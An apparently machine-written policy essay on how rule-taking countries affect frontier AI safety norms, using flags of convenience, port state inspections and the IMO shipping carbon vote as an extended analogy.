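# Whether rule-taking countries can strengthen or weaken global frontier AI safety norms

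## What rule-taking countries are and where AI safety rules take hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, useful for tasks as varied as writing software, drafting contracts and planning experiments. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people nearly everywhere use them. Only a few governments write rules for those companies. Every other government adopts the rules, adapts them, ignores them or offers looser ones, and its choice may strengthen or weaken the safety regime they create.

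A rule-taking country is one that mostly adopts or adapts AI rules from elsewhere and has no frontier developer of its own to regulate. A rule-making country is a jurisdiction whose rules others copy or must meet, either because it hosts frontier developers, as the United States and China do, or because it controls a large market, as the European Union does. The US state of California also qualifies because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Switzerland is a strong example of rule-taking. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found only one Swiss instrument on general-purpose AI, and expert reviewers attributed the lack of others to reliance on the reach of EU law.

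The policy literature usually calls the larger rule-taking countries "middle powers". Schwab and colleagues use the term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, regional examples or negotiators. They count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's law. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below that threshold as of July 2026. One large training run could change either country's classification.

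The United Kingdom is also an awkward case. Its AI Security Institute is among the world's leading testers of frontier models, but it has no power to act on what it finds, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in British law on the provider of a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind also has its head office in London, though its parent company is American. Schwab and colleagues include the EU in their sample too because no frontier developer has its headquarters there, even though other legislatures borrow from its AI Act. Despite having written that law, the EU had to negotiate for access to a frontier model. PPC Land reported that on 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed an agreement with the American developer Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, which had launched in April. The Commission's own enforcement powers began two months later.

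### What the norms require today

A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how developers and governments assess, test, restrict or report on frontier AI. Many of these norms began as company promises. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated plans for managing frontier risks during 2025. They judged in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. The EU AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and a US executive order of June 2026 now cover all the main norms between them.

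| Norm | A current instrument | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | EU AI Act: providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
| Testing before release | US executive order: developers may give the government early access | No |
| Incident reporting | SB 53: large developers must report critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Prohibited capabilities | EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | Yes, with a start date of 2 December 2026 |
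| Government power to delay or withdraw a model | EU AI Office's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |

The row on prohibited capabilities has the least in it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a ban on two kinds of plainly harmful output, but the ban does not cover a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon. Lawmakers elsewhere tend to forbid conduct. Across the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait for someone to misuse it.

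The EU has gone furthest with model-level duties, which fall on whoever builds a model rather than whoever uses it. Its law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the provider can contest this. A Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, explains how to meet the duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues".

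A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 but expanded the Office's duties. The Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It is doubtful that the Office can handle this work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030.

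California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower and works mainly through disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on companies above a revenue threshold. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue transparency reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

Federal AI policy in the United States is voluntary on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based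 on classified tests of their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Ten days later the US government took two models off the market anyway, by another route. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control directive, received on 12 June, that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban also covered citizens of allied countries. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

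Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that such a narrow flaw did not justify a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Officials first eased the ban for some trusted American organisations and then lifted it less than three weeks after imposing it, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear why they changed their minds.

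Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access to the model, along with everyone else, because a foreign commerce ministry sent a letter to a foreign company.

### Four places where a rule can attach

A government can apply a rule to developers based in its country, to developers that sell models there, to compute located there, or to users. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. A host country is one where data centres, firms or researchers are physically located.

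In a hypothetical case, a company in San Francisco designs a model called Heron, trains it in a rented data centre in Malaysia, and has its engineers in California use it for six months to write code for a successor. The company then sells Heron in Europe and Kenya, and a bank in Nairobi builds a customer service system on it.

When a California company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, the US and California governments can require a risk assessment or a security plan from the company, wherever its servers are. Malaysia has authority over the building and its electricity supply, so it could make permits conditional on reports about what the chips are doing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such reports might work without revealing the content of the computation. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random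 chips, and a chip that fails to reply in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. This remains largely a proposal. When Belfield wrote, American companies had to notify their government of large data centres and frontier training runs, but Trump revoked the Biden-era order that required this in January 2025. The United States can also influence the Malaysian site through its export controls on advanced chips. Kenya has no leverage during training, and the EU's leverage depends on whether the company later sells there.

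While the company's engineers are using Heron internally, California has the clearest authority, because SB 53 expressly covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. Malaysia keeps its authority only if Heron still runs on Malaysian servers, and the bank in Nairobi does not know about the model at this stage.

The EU can exert influence at the point of sale. A market-access rule sets conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell it in a market, wherever it was built, so the EU can make demands of a Californian company without asking the United States. Kenya could pass the same rule, but the company would lose much less by staying out of Kenya's market. The United States can also act at this stage, as it did in June, and stop the sale everywhere at once.

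How much a market's rules help people outside that market is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that developers can comply separately in each market, selling the same model everywhere and adding the European paperwork only for European customers. The counterargument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market costs too much, so developers follow the European standard everywhere. That seems more convincing for safeguards that developers train into the model, while the first argument seems stronger for risk reports and disclosures. A rule-taking country that relies on EU rules is therefore more likely to get the safer model than the reports and disclosures about it.

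Kenya gains direct authority once the bank starts using Heron. Its financial supervisor can tell the bank what to check, whom to notify when something fails, and when to switch the system off. Every country has this power over its own users, and most rule-taking countries have stopped there. Outside EU law and a South Korean statute, Schwab and colleagues found almost no rules that applied to a model before its developer released it. Power over users is limited, because a bank can stop using Heron but cannot retrain it or find out what the developer's own tests showed.

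### The gap before release

Market access may be the strongest tool of a jurisdiction without frontier developers, but it does not cover what happens before the sale. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the law's scope, covers providers who place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are located. Placing on the market is the only trigger for models alone. AI systems, meaning a model together with the interface, tools and permissions that let it do things, have a second trigger, "putting into service".

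*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), whose commentary was updated in May 2026, reviews the arguments over whether the law covers a model that a company uses only internally and concludes that the question is open. On the narrow reading, such a model has never been placed on the market. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble) supports this reading because it starts the duties for models when they are placed on the market. The law's definition of a general-purpose model also supports it, because it excludes models used for research and prototyping before that point.

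On the broad reading, the rules cover an internal model once it becomes part of a system that is put into service. "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use in the Union, and a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. An internal model is of little use until someone connects it to code, data and tools, so few internal models would fall outside the rules on this reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) support it by listing a model's use for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. However, the same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. There are also exceptions for systems that serve only scientific research and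 for development work before deployment. Pistillo favours the broad reading and regards the exceptions as narrow.

Even the broad reading requires some link to the EU, such as staff there who use the system or receive its output. Heron's engineers work in California, so unless a colleague in Paris works with Heron or its output, the EU has little basis for applying its rules during those six months.

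The gap is smaller for a model that will be sold in Europe. The Act and the Code require providers of covered models to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development, so selling a model in Europe creates duties that extend to its training. The rules don't cover models that a developer never sells in Europe, including those it never sells anywhere. These models may matter more as companies use their best models to build the next ones. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones.

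A country could instead base its law's reach on potential harm. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, suggested that Britain cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country, whether or not they sell there. They meant this as a backstop for emergencies, with Britain normally relying on foreign regulators. Such a clause would close the legal gap, but enforcing it against a company with no customers, staff or servers in Britain would be harder. As of July 2026, Britain also had no general AI statute that could include the clause.

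How a rule-taking country can strengthen or weaken this regime depends on four things. The first is what moves. Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity, or only its legal home, to a jurisdiction with lighter rules. Heron's maker could move its registered office, its servers or its researchers, and each move would change which rules apply in a different way. The second is what the country gains, whether fees, investment, skilled people or early access to models, because the more it gains, the more it will want in return for withdrawing its offer. The third is who can exclude the country or its customers. The EU can close its market to a model, and the United States can withhold chips or the model itself. The fourth is where the harm falls. A country that would suffer from a badly tested model has its own reason to tighten its rules, but one that receives the investment while other countries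 bear the risk will probably need someone else to give it a reason.

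## Flags of convenience and the port inspections that checked them

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country, without moving the ship, its crew or the company's head office. Small countries with cheap, lightly regulated registers became popular with foreign owners after the Second World War, and larger countries later responded by inspecting ships entering their ports. Shipping therefore provides decades of evidence on whether a few permissive countries can lower everyone else's standards, and on what other countries can do about it.

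### How a ship gets a nationality

No country rules the high seas, so international law puts each ship under the authority of one country, the flag state. The flag state's safety, labour and environmental laws apply on board, and on the high seas other countries generally may not interfere. The flag state must also keep its ships under effective control. According to Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'*, a country can keep foreign inspectors off its ships only because it has taken responsibility for policing them.

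Each country decides which ships may fly its flag. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed making the link a condition for other countries to recognise a ship's nationality, but a diplomatic conference dropped that wording in 1958. Guinea later argued before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that it could disregard the flag of the Saiga because the ship's flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had no jurisdiction over its owner or operator. The tribunal rejected the argument in 1999, holding that a country that suspects poor control of a ship can only report the matter to the flag state.

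A ship therefore need not have any connection to the country whose flag it flies. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) gives the example of a Greek company's ship that can be Liberian under international law even though the company has no Liberian crew or lenders and the ship will never stop in Liberia.

### What an open registry sells

An open registry, which critics call a flag of convenience, is a ship register that accepts foreign owners. The owner pays a fee, meets conditions such as a limit on the ship's age, and receives a nationality for the ship. The owner then pays lower taxes and avoids the home country's regulations, including its rules on crewing. Some registries also help owners conceal who they are.

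Every flag state is supposed to follow the main international safety rules, so flags of convenience are cheaper partly because the countries offering them haven't signed some other conventions, and partly because they don't check whether ships comply. Vuillemey counted the maritime conventions each flag state had ratified and found that some had ratified all eight environmental conventions and others none.

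A registry is an attractive source of revenue for a small country because it needs no port, shipyard or fleet. A country with few ships of its own also gives up almost nothing by charging foreigners little, much as a tax haven does. Some of the money goes elsewhere because private companies often run the registries, and the managers of the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries are in the United States. A large registry also brings influence over rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The flag state bears little of the risk, since oil spilled by a Liberian-flagged tanker that never visits Liberia washes up on another country's coast.

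Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest ship registers. On 1 January 2025 they held 17.4, 15.2 and 12.5 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, 45.1 percent in total, according to *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), the annual survey by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A year later, Liberia had 447 million deadweight tons (a measure of how much weight ships can carry), Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 44 percent of the world total, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Most of the ships' owners are in other countries. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, and UNCTAD found 88 percent of it under foreign flags.

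### Why owners change flags

Open registries' share of the world's container ship tonnage rose from 19.6 percent in 1980 to 82.3 percent in 2019. Vuillemey calculated these shares using a broad definition that covers 50 countries. Their share of the whole merchant fleet rose from 42.2 to 75.4 percent under the same definition, and from 30.4 to 55.1 percent under the International Transport Workers' Federation's narrower list of 35 countries.

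Those totals could have risen without any owner changing flags, for instance if Greek-flagged fleets had shrunk while new companies registered in Panama from the start. To check whether owners did change flags, Vuillemey traced the month-by-month history of 1,715 merchant ships, all above 50,000 gross tons, that ended service between 2000 and 2019. He compared each ship and each owner with itself over time and found that use of open registries was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners were moving existing ships, but this rise is much smaller than the rise in the totals, so the make-up of the fleet must have changed too.

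It is harder to show that owners moved to cut costs. Vuillemey found that ships were more likely to switch to an open registry when freight rates were low, but many other things change along with freight rates. For a cleaner test, he used shipwrecks. Losing a ship at sea suddenly tightens a company's finances, and although poor maintenance makes a loss more likely, its timing depends largely on weather and crew mistakes. He therefore compared the company's other ships in the three months after a loss with the same ships, under the same owner, at other times.

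After losing a ship, the companies became more likely to reflag their remaining ships, including to countries on the federation's list. The causal evidence is fairly thin. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the move to open registries is no longer significant under the broader definition, perhaps because too few ships in the sample were still outside it. The random timing of the losses helps to show that losing a ship leads to reflagging, but not that tight money is the reason. A wreck can also bring an insurance payout, higher premiums and unwelcome attention from the authorities, any of which might make an owner want a different flag.

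Owners' motives for changing flags are clearer at the end of a ship's life. Breaking up a large ship cleanly is expensive, while yards in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan pay owners for the steel and dismantle the ships on beaches, with serious risks to workers and the sea. An owner worried about its reputation can sell the ship to an intermediary, which changes the name and flag for the trip to the beach. Vuillemey defined a "last-voyage flag" as one a ship adopted within three months of being scrapped. He found none among the large ships scrapped in 2005. By 2019, 55.2 percent of large ships scrapped had one, and Palau supplied 59.5 percent of those flags.

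The European Union has required large ships under its members' flags to use approved recycling yards since the end of 2018. UNCTAD reports that none of the 43 yards the EU has approved are in South Asia, though Bangladesh and India together handled over 77 percent of the world's ship recycling in 2024. An owner can escape the rule by switching the ship to a non-EU flag before its last voyage. A rule on AI developers that depended only on where a company was registered would have the same weakness.

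### What happens when the ship reaches port

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. A ship in port is in that country's territory, whatever flag it flies, so inspectors can board it without the flag state's permission and hold it to international standards that the flag state never ratified.

A single country that inspected strictly might lose trade to neighboring ports. Countries therefore inspect in regional groups, under agreements to share results. The best known is the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, which covers Canada and most of coastal Europe. It has 27 active members, after suspending Russia in May 2022. There are eight other regional agreements, and the US Coast Guard runs its own inspections.

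Suppose an old cargo ship with a Comoros flag is heading for Antwerp. A shared database holds its inspection history under a permanent IMO number, which stays the same when the owner changes the ship's name or flag. Inspectors decide whether to inspect the ship partly by its risk rating, which depends in part on the flag's record. They check its certificates, the crew's contracts, and the ship's condition, including its fire doors and lifeboats. They record minor faults for the owner to fix. If the faults are serious, they detain the ship until the owner repairs them or commits to doing so, though they may let it leave for a repair yard. Each day of detention costs the owner money.

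A ship that keeps failing inspections can be banned from ports throughout the region. *Port State Control*, the Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, lists 45 such bans over three years. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for not going to the agreed repair yard, and one for leaving port in defiance of a detention. In 2025, inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found faults in 9,879 and detained ships 688 times.

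Vuillemey also found that ships were significantly more likely to change flag, name, operator or legal owner in the three months after a detention. Changes of legal owner rose more than changes of the owner who ultimately profits, which suggests that some companies kept the ship and moved it to a new subsidiary. Nearly 90 percent of the registered shipowning entities he counted in 2020 owned a single ship, which protects the rest of the group if that ship causes a disaster. A ship keeps its IMO number through these changes, so it can't escape its inspection record, but it can still move from a bad flag to a better one that will accept it.

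### The blacklist test

The Paris group publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. A ship can qualify as low risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and the flag state has undergone an IMO audit. One neglected ship can therefore make the flag less valuable to every other owner who uses it, which gives the flag state a reason to care about the condition of its ships.

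A simple ranking by detention rate would be unfair to small fleets, where one or two bad ships can produce a high rate by chance. The explanatory note in the Paris MoU report sets out a statistical test instead. For a flag with N inspections, the limit for the black list is:

limit = Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

Here p is 0.07, the 7 percent detention rate that the group chose as its yardstick, and Np is the number of detentions a flag would have at that rate. The square root measures how far the number would usually stray from Np by chance, and multiplying it by 1.645 sets the limit at 95 percent certainty. The 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the limit goes on the black list. Subtracting the 0.5 and the last term, instead of adding them, gives the limit for the white list, which a flag has to stay below.

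Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections and 276 detentions from 2023 to 2025. The detentions were far below both the limit of 476, which is calculated from a 7 percent detention rate, and the white-list limit of 408.

Inspectors detained Comoros ships 59 times in 254 inspections, more than twice the limit of 25. The limit is the 17.8 detentions expected at the yardstick rate of 7%, plus a margin of 6.7 for chance variation and a fixed correction of 0.5.

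| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | White-list limit | Black-list limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | 331 | 392 | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | 369 | 433 | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | 8.6 | 22 | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | 10.6 | 25 | Black |

South Korea is on the grey list mostly because it had too few inspections, even though its detention rate is lower than Liberia's. The white list is for flags whose detention rate is below 7 percent by more than chance would explain, and 219 inspections are too few to show this at South Korea's rate of 4.1 percent. South Korea would have needed a rate below 3.9 percent, while a flag with as many inspections as Liberia needs only to stay below about 6.5 percent. With eight detentions instead of nine, South Korea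 would have been on the white list.

The 7 percent yardstick is also generous, since the average detention rate over the three years was about 4 percent. The explanatory note nevertheless describes blacklisted flags as significantly worse than average. Panama's ships did clearly worse than average, but Panama is still on the white list. The Paris members plan to introduce a revised method in July 2027.

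Even so, the ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5 percent of the inspections in those three years but about 20 percent of the detentions.

### A race to the middle

DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, found that although shipowners could choose their regulator, registries had not all cut their standards to the lowest level, because other countries and organisations had made low standards costly. Port inspectors detained substandard ships. Labour groups took action against ships that failed to meet international labour standards. Some governments refused goods obtained outside the terms of international agreements. An owner who saved money on a lax flag could lose it again through delays and lost business, so the larger open registries came under pressure to raise their standards.

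Standards in the traditional maritime countries moved the other way. Several created second or "international" registers to keep their own shipowners from leaving. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) says these generally have less stringent conditions than the national registers, but defends them as a responsible answer to flags of convenience. DeSombre calls the result a competition for the middle ground.

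The second registers are now sizeable. Portugal's, in Madeira, grew by 21.8 percent in 2024 to 35.8 million deadweight tons, according to UNCTAD, and passed the fleets of Cyprus and Indonesia. Denmark and Norway run similar registers. Inspectors detained Danish and Norwegian ships in only 1.3 percent of inspections, so whatever the two countries gave up to keep their shipowners has not led to many unsafe ships in port.

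The big open registries, however, no longer rank at the bottom, which is why the industry objects to the phrase "flag of convenience". Lloyd's List's *Flags of Deceit could take shipping back to the bad old days* recalls the argument that the division between good national registers and second-rate open ones had become outdated, since many open registries did better than national ones on measures such as detentions. In the International Chamber of Shipping's scorecard for 2025–2026, the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark out of 19, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The chamber is not a fully disinterested judge, since it represents shipowners, who are the registries' customers.

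The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which has campaigned against flags of convenience since 1948, maintains that they still dominate the lists of substandard ships. About three quarters of the world fleet now uses these flags, which Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states* says are "more politely" known as open registries.

The Paris figures partly support both sides. The Bahamas had a detention rate of 2.5 percent, slightly lower than Britain's or Greece's, while Viet Nam, whose registered fleet is mostly Vietnamese-owned, is on the black list. But Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had a rate of 4.5 percent, a little above the average for all flags, and most of the blacklisted flags belong to small countries that register foreign ships. The terms "flag of convenience" and "open registry" both cover the Bahamas as well as Comoros,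 so neither is a good guide to whether a ship is safe.

A large part of the fleet is in the middle ground that DeSombre describes, but many ships do not end up there. Vuillemey found that as ships aged and changed flags, each new flag state had on average ratified fewer conventions than the one before. A respectable registry can improve its own record by refusing old ships, but those ships often keep sailing under a worse flag.

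The share of inspections that led to detention rose from 2.99 percent in 2019 to 4.18 percent in 2025, and the Paris MoU warns in its report that standards may be slipping. But the rate was already about 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so the increase is smaller over a longer period. Inspectors also choose ships by risk, so a higher rate may partly reflect better choices. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the increase. An ageing fleet may be part of the explanation, since UNCTAD found that the average ship was more than three years older in 2024 than a decade earlier.

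The three lists have hardly changed in the meantime. Because the yardstick is fixed at 7 percent, a large flag's detention rate can rise a good deal before the flag drops off the white list. Standards on many ships could therefore decline without consequences for any registry.

### Ships that stay out of reach

Port inspections depend on ships needing to enter the port, and a growing number no longer do. The shadow fleet consists mostly of old tankers, often with unclear ownership and no proper insurance, that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. It grew quickly after Western governments capped the price of Russian crude at the end of 2022. The insurer Allianz, cited by Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, estimates that the shadow fleet has about 600 tankers, roughly 17 percent of the world's tanker fleet, and that they have been involved in more than 50 incidents.

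These ships pass along European coasts on their way to buyers elsewhere, often without calling at a European port. The Paris MoU report acknowledges that such ships fall outside its inspection system. The EU's AI rules have a comparable gap for models that developers never sell in Europe.

The gap also distorts the lists, because a registry can escape the black list by attracting ships that stay away from the inspectors. Gabon authorized a company based in the United Arab Emirates to run its ship register in 2018, and by 2024 the shadow fleet had made it the fastest-growing registry in the world by tonnage. Paris inspectors carried out only two inspections of Gabonese ships in 2025 and detained neither. A flag needs at least 30 inspections over three years to appear on any of the three lists, and Gabon is on none of them.

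Exclusion had some effect. Panama and other cooperative registries struck off hundreds of ships under sanctions, as RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* describes. The large registries value their access to Western markets, and pressure on them worked much as DeSombre's account would predict. The owners then moved their ships to smaller registries. According to UNCTAD, the average time between a ship coming under sanctions and changing flags fell by half in 2025.

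Others stopped using a real registry. A ship with a false flag claims a nationality that no country gave it, sometimes with papers from a register that does not exist. The IMO's secretariat counted 529 such ships in early 2026. Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* reports that 356 of them had no classification society, the private body that normally surveys a ship's condition. The list later reached 580 ships, up from 470 at the end of 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Some tankers had begun to claim the flags of Syria and Myanmar, neither of which has an international register.

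Official records have made this fraud easier. Lloyd's List's *Fake flag investigation prompts IMO data review* revealed that the IMO's database had listed fraudulent registries as governments' official contacts. The IMO is preparing guidelines on ship registration, partly to combat the fraud, but UNCTAD notes that they will not be mandatory.

DeSombre's theory that exclusion raises standards therefore holds only for owners who want what the excluding countries offer. Owners who have already lost those markets, or never needed them, have little reason to pay for a good flag, and the penalties may push them towards worse ones. The United States has recently shown more interest in using its ports as leverage. In May 2025 its Federal Maritime Commission began investigating open registries under a law that allows port fees of up to $1 million per voyage, according to the research group Global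 Financial Integrity. Such fees could put pressure on Panama or Liberia, but would have little effect on a tanker that sails between Russia and Asia.

A ship flying a false flag is legally stateless, so it loses the protection of a flag state and other countries can board it at sea. A tanker genuinely registered in a country with lax oversight is better protected, because it keeps its right of passage and its flag state keeps exclusive jurisdiction over it.

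Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that this protection should be conditional. Older debates were about whether a small country could control a foreign-owned fleet. He thinks the Marshall Islands has shown that it can, with a few offices, reputable surveyors and a willingness to remove bad ships from its register. The newer problem is "flags of deceit", the Lloyd's List name for countries that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet. In his view, a country that is plainly unwilling to control its ships cannot demand that other countries leave them alone. Those countries could accept the registration as valid and still refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive authority.

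Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's proposal would extend enforcement from the port to the open sea, where the shadow fleet sails. The Saiga judgment is an obstacle, because the tribunal said that a country could only report its concerns to the flag state. He replies that the judges confused whether a registration is valid with whether other countries must defer to it. His proposal would also give naval powers a new reason to stop other countries' ships, and much would depend on how they proved that a flag state was unwilling to act. In August 2025, for example, Comoros withdrew its private agents' authority to register ships and returned the issuing of certificates to government control. A coastal country would have to decide whether that reform was genuine before boarding a Comoros-flagged tanker.

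## The shipping carbon vote: when registry states can block a rule

Flag states also vote on the rules that port inspectors enforce. Each IMO member has one vote, but some of the organization's thresholds also count the tonnage registered under each flag. A few small countries with large open registries, which sell registration to foreign shipowners, therefore have unusual influence over the rules. The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, shows the extent of that influence.

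### What ships would have to do

The framework would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tons and become a new chapter in Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). Each ship would have to reduce its fuel's emissions intensity, the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) describes two targets for each year. The lower target is a 4 percent cut relative to ordinary fuel in 2028, rising to 30 percent in 2035, and the upper target rises from 17 to 43 percent over the same period.

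A ship that met the lower target but missed the upper one would pay $100 for each tonne of the shortfall. The price would rise to $380 for each tonne below the lower target, though owners could instead buy surplus units from ships that had done better than required. A ship burning ordinary fuel in 2028 would owe $380 a tonne on 4 percent of its emissions and $100 a tonne on the next 13 percent, or about $28 for every tonne it emitted.

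The payments would go into a fund that rewards the use of very clean fuels and helps poorer countries with the transition. Researchers at University College London (UCL), whose analysis Gabbatiss cites, expected the fund to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. They expected the measures to cut emissions to only 10 percent below the 2008 level by 2030, half the IMO's minimum goal.

### Who can stop an amendment

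The treaty sets separate tests for adoption, which is a vote at the meeting, and acceptance, which determines whether the adopted rule takes effect. Accounts of the voting rules often merge the two. Herbert Engineering's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, for example, describes a vote that needs two thirds of eligible countries, representing more than half of shipping tonnage.

Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, according to the treaty text in *Article 16 Amendments*. Tonnage doesn't matter at this stage, and abstentions aren't counted.

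Acceptance of an amendment depends partly on tonnage. Amendments to an annex normally take effect by tacit acceptance, which means they take effect unless enough parties object. Under an IMO resolution on fuel-consumption data, for example, the amendment would take effect unless a third of the parties objected, or parties with at least half of the world's gross tonnage did. The alternative is explicit acceptance, in which two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's tonnage, must declare that they accept the rule.

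The three largest registries published their own tonnage in Liberian Registry's *Maritime Coalition Representing Half the World's Fleet Calls for Consensus* (2026). Liberia had 300 million gross tons, Panama about 228 million and the Marshall Islands nearly 200 million. Panama's figure was 13 percent of the world total, so the total was about 1,750 million and the three together had between 41 and 42 percent. (Their share is slightly higher in deadweight tons, but the treaty counts gross tons.)

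| Stage | What stops the rule | What the three registries would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | More than a third of the votes cast | 31 more votes, if 100 parties vote |
| Tacit acceptance | Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Objections from countries with about 150 million more gross tons |
| Explicit acceptance | Too few parties accept, or those that accept have less than half of world tonnage | Countries with about another 9 percent of tonnage to refuse or do nothing |

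The three countries cannot block a rule alone at any stage. Without the Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama have only 30 percent of world tonnage. But they would come much closer to blocking one under explicit acceptance, because every government that was slow to accept the rule would in effect count against it. Countries that host data centres would have a similar advantage if an AI treaty took effect only once countries with half of the world's computing capacity had ratified it.

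The shipowners' association BIMCO says in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that tacit acceptance has been the IMO's norm for the past 50 years. Tacit acceptance gives shipowners a fixed date for a rule to take effect, at least 16 months after adoption. Under explicit acceptance, the framework's start date would have been uncertain and probably much later, and the framework might never have started.

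### From the Marshall Islands' campaign to the first delay

The push for a global rule on shipping emissions began with a registry state, the Marshall Islands, a low-lying country threatened by rising seas. It called for action in 2015, during the negotiations for the Paris climate agreement. Subramanian (2025), in *The United States Is Trying to Sink Global Shipping's Climate Pact*, calls this an extraordinary step for a government that earned much of its revenue from ship registration. Its foreign minister, Tony de Brum, argued that the solution had to be global because owners whom one registry refused would "simply jump to another registry". Any registry that imposed a carbon rule alone would lose customers, so a country that wanted both the rule and the revenue needed all the others to adopt it too.

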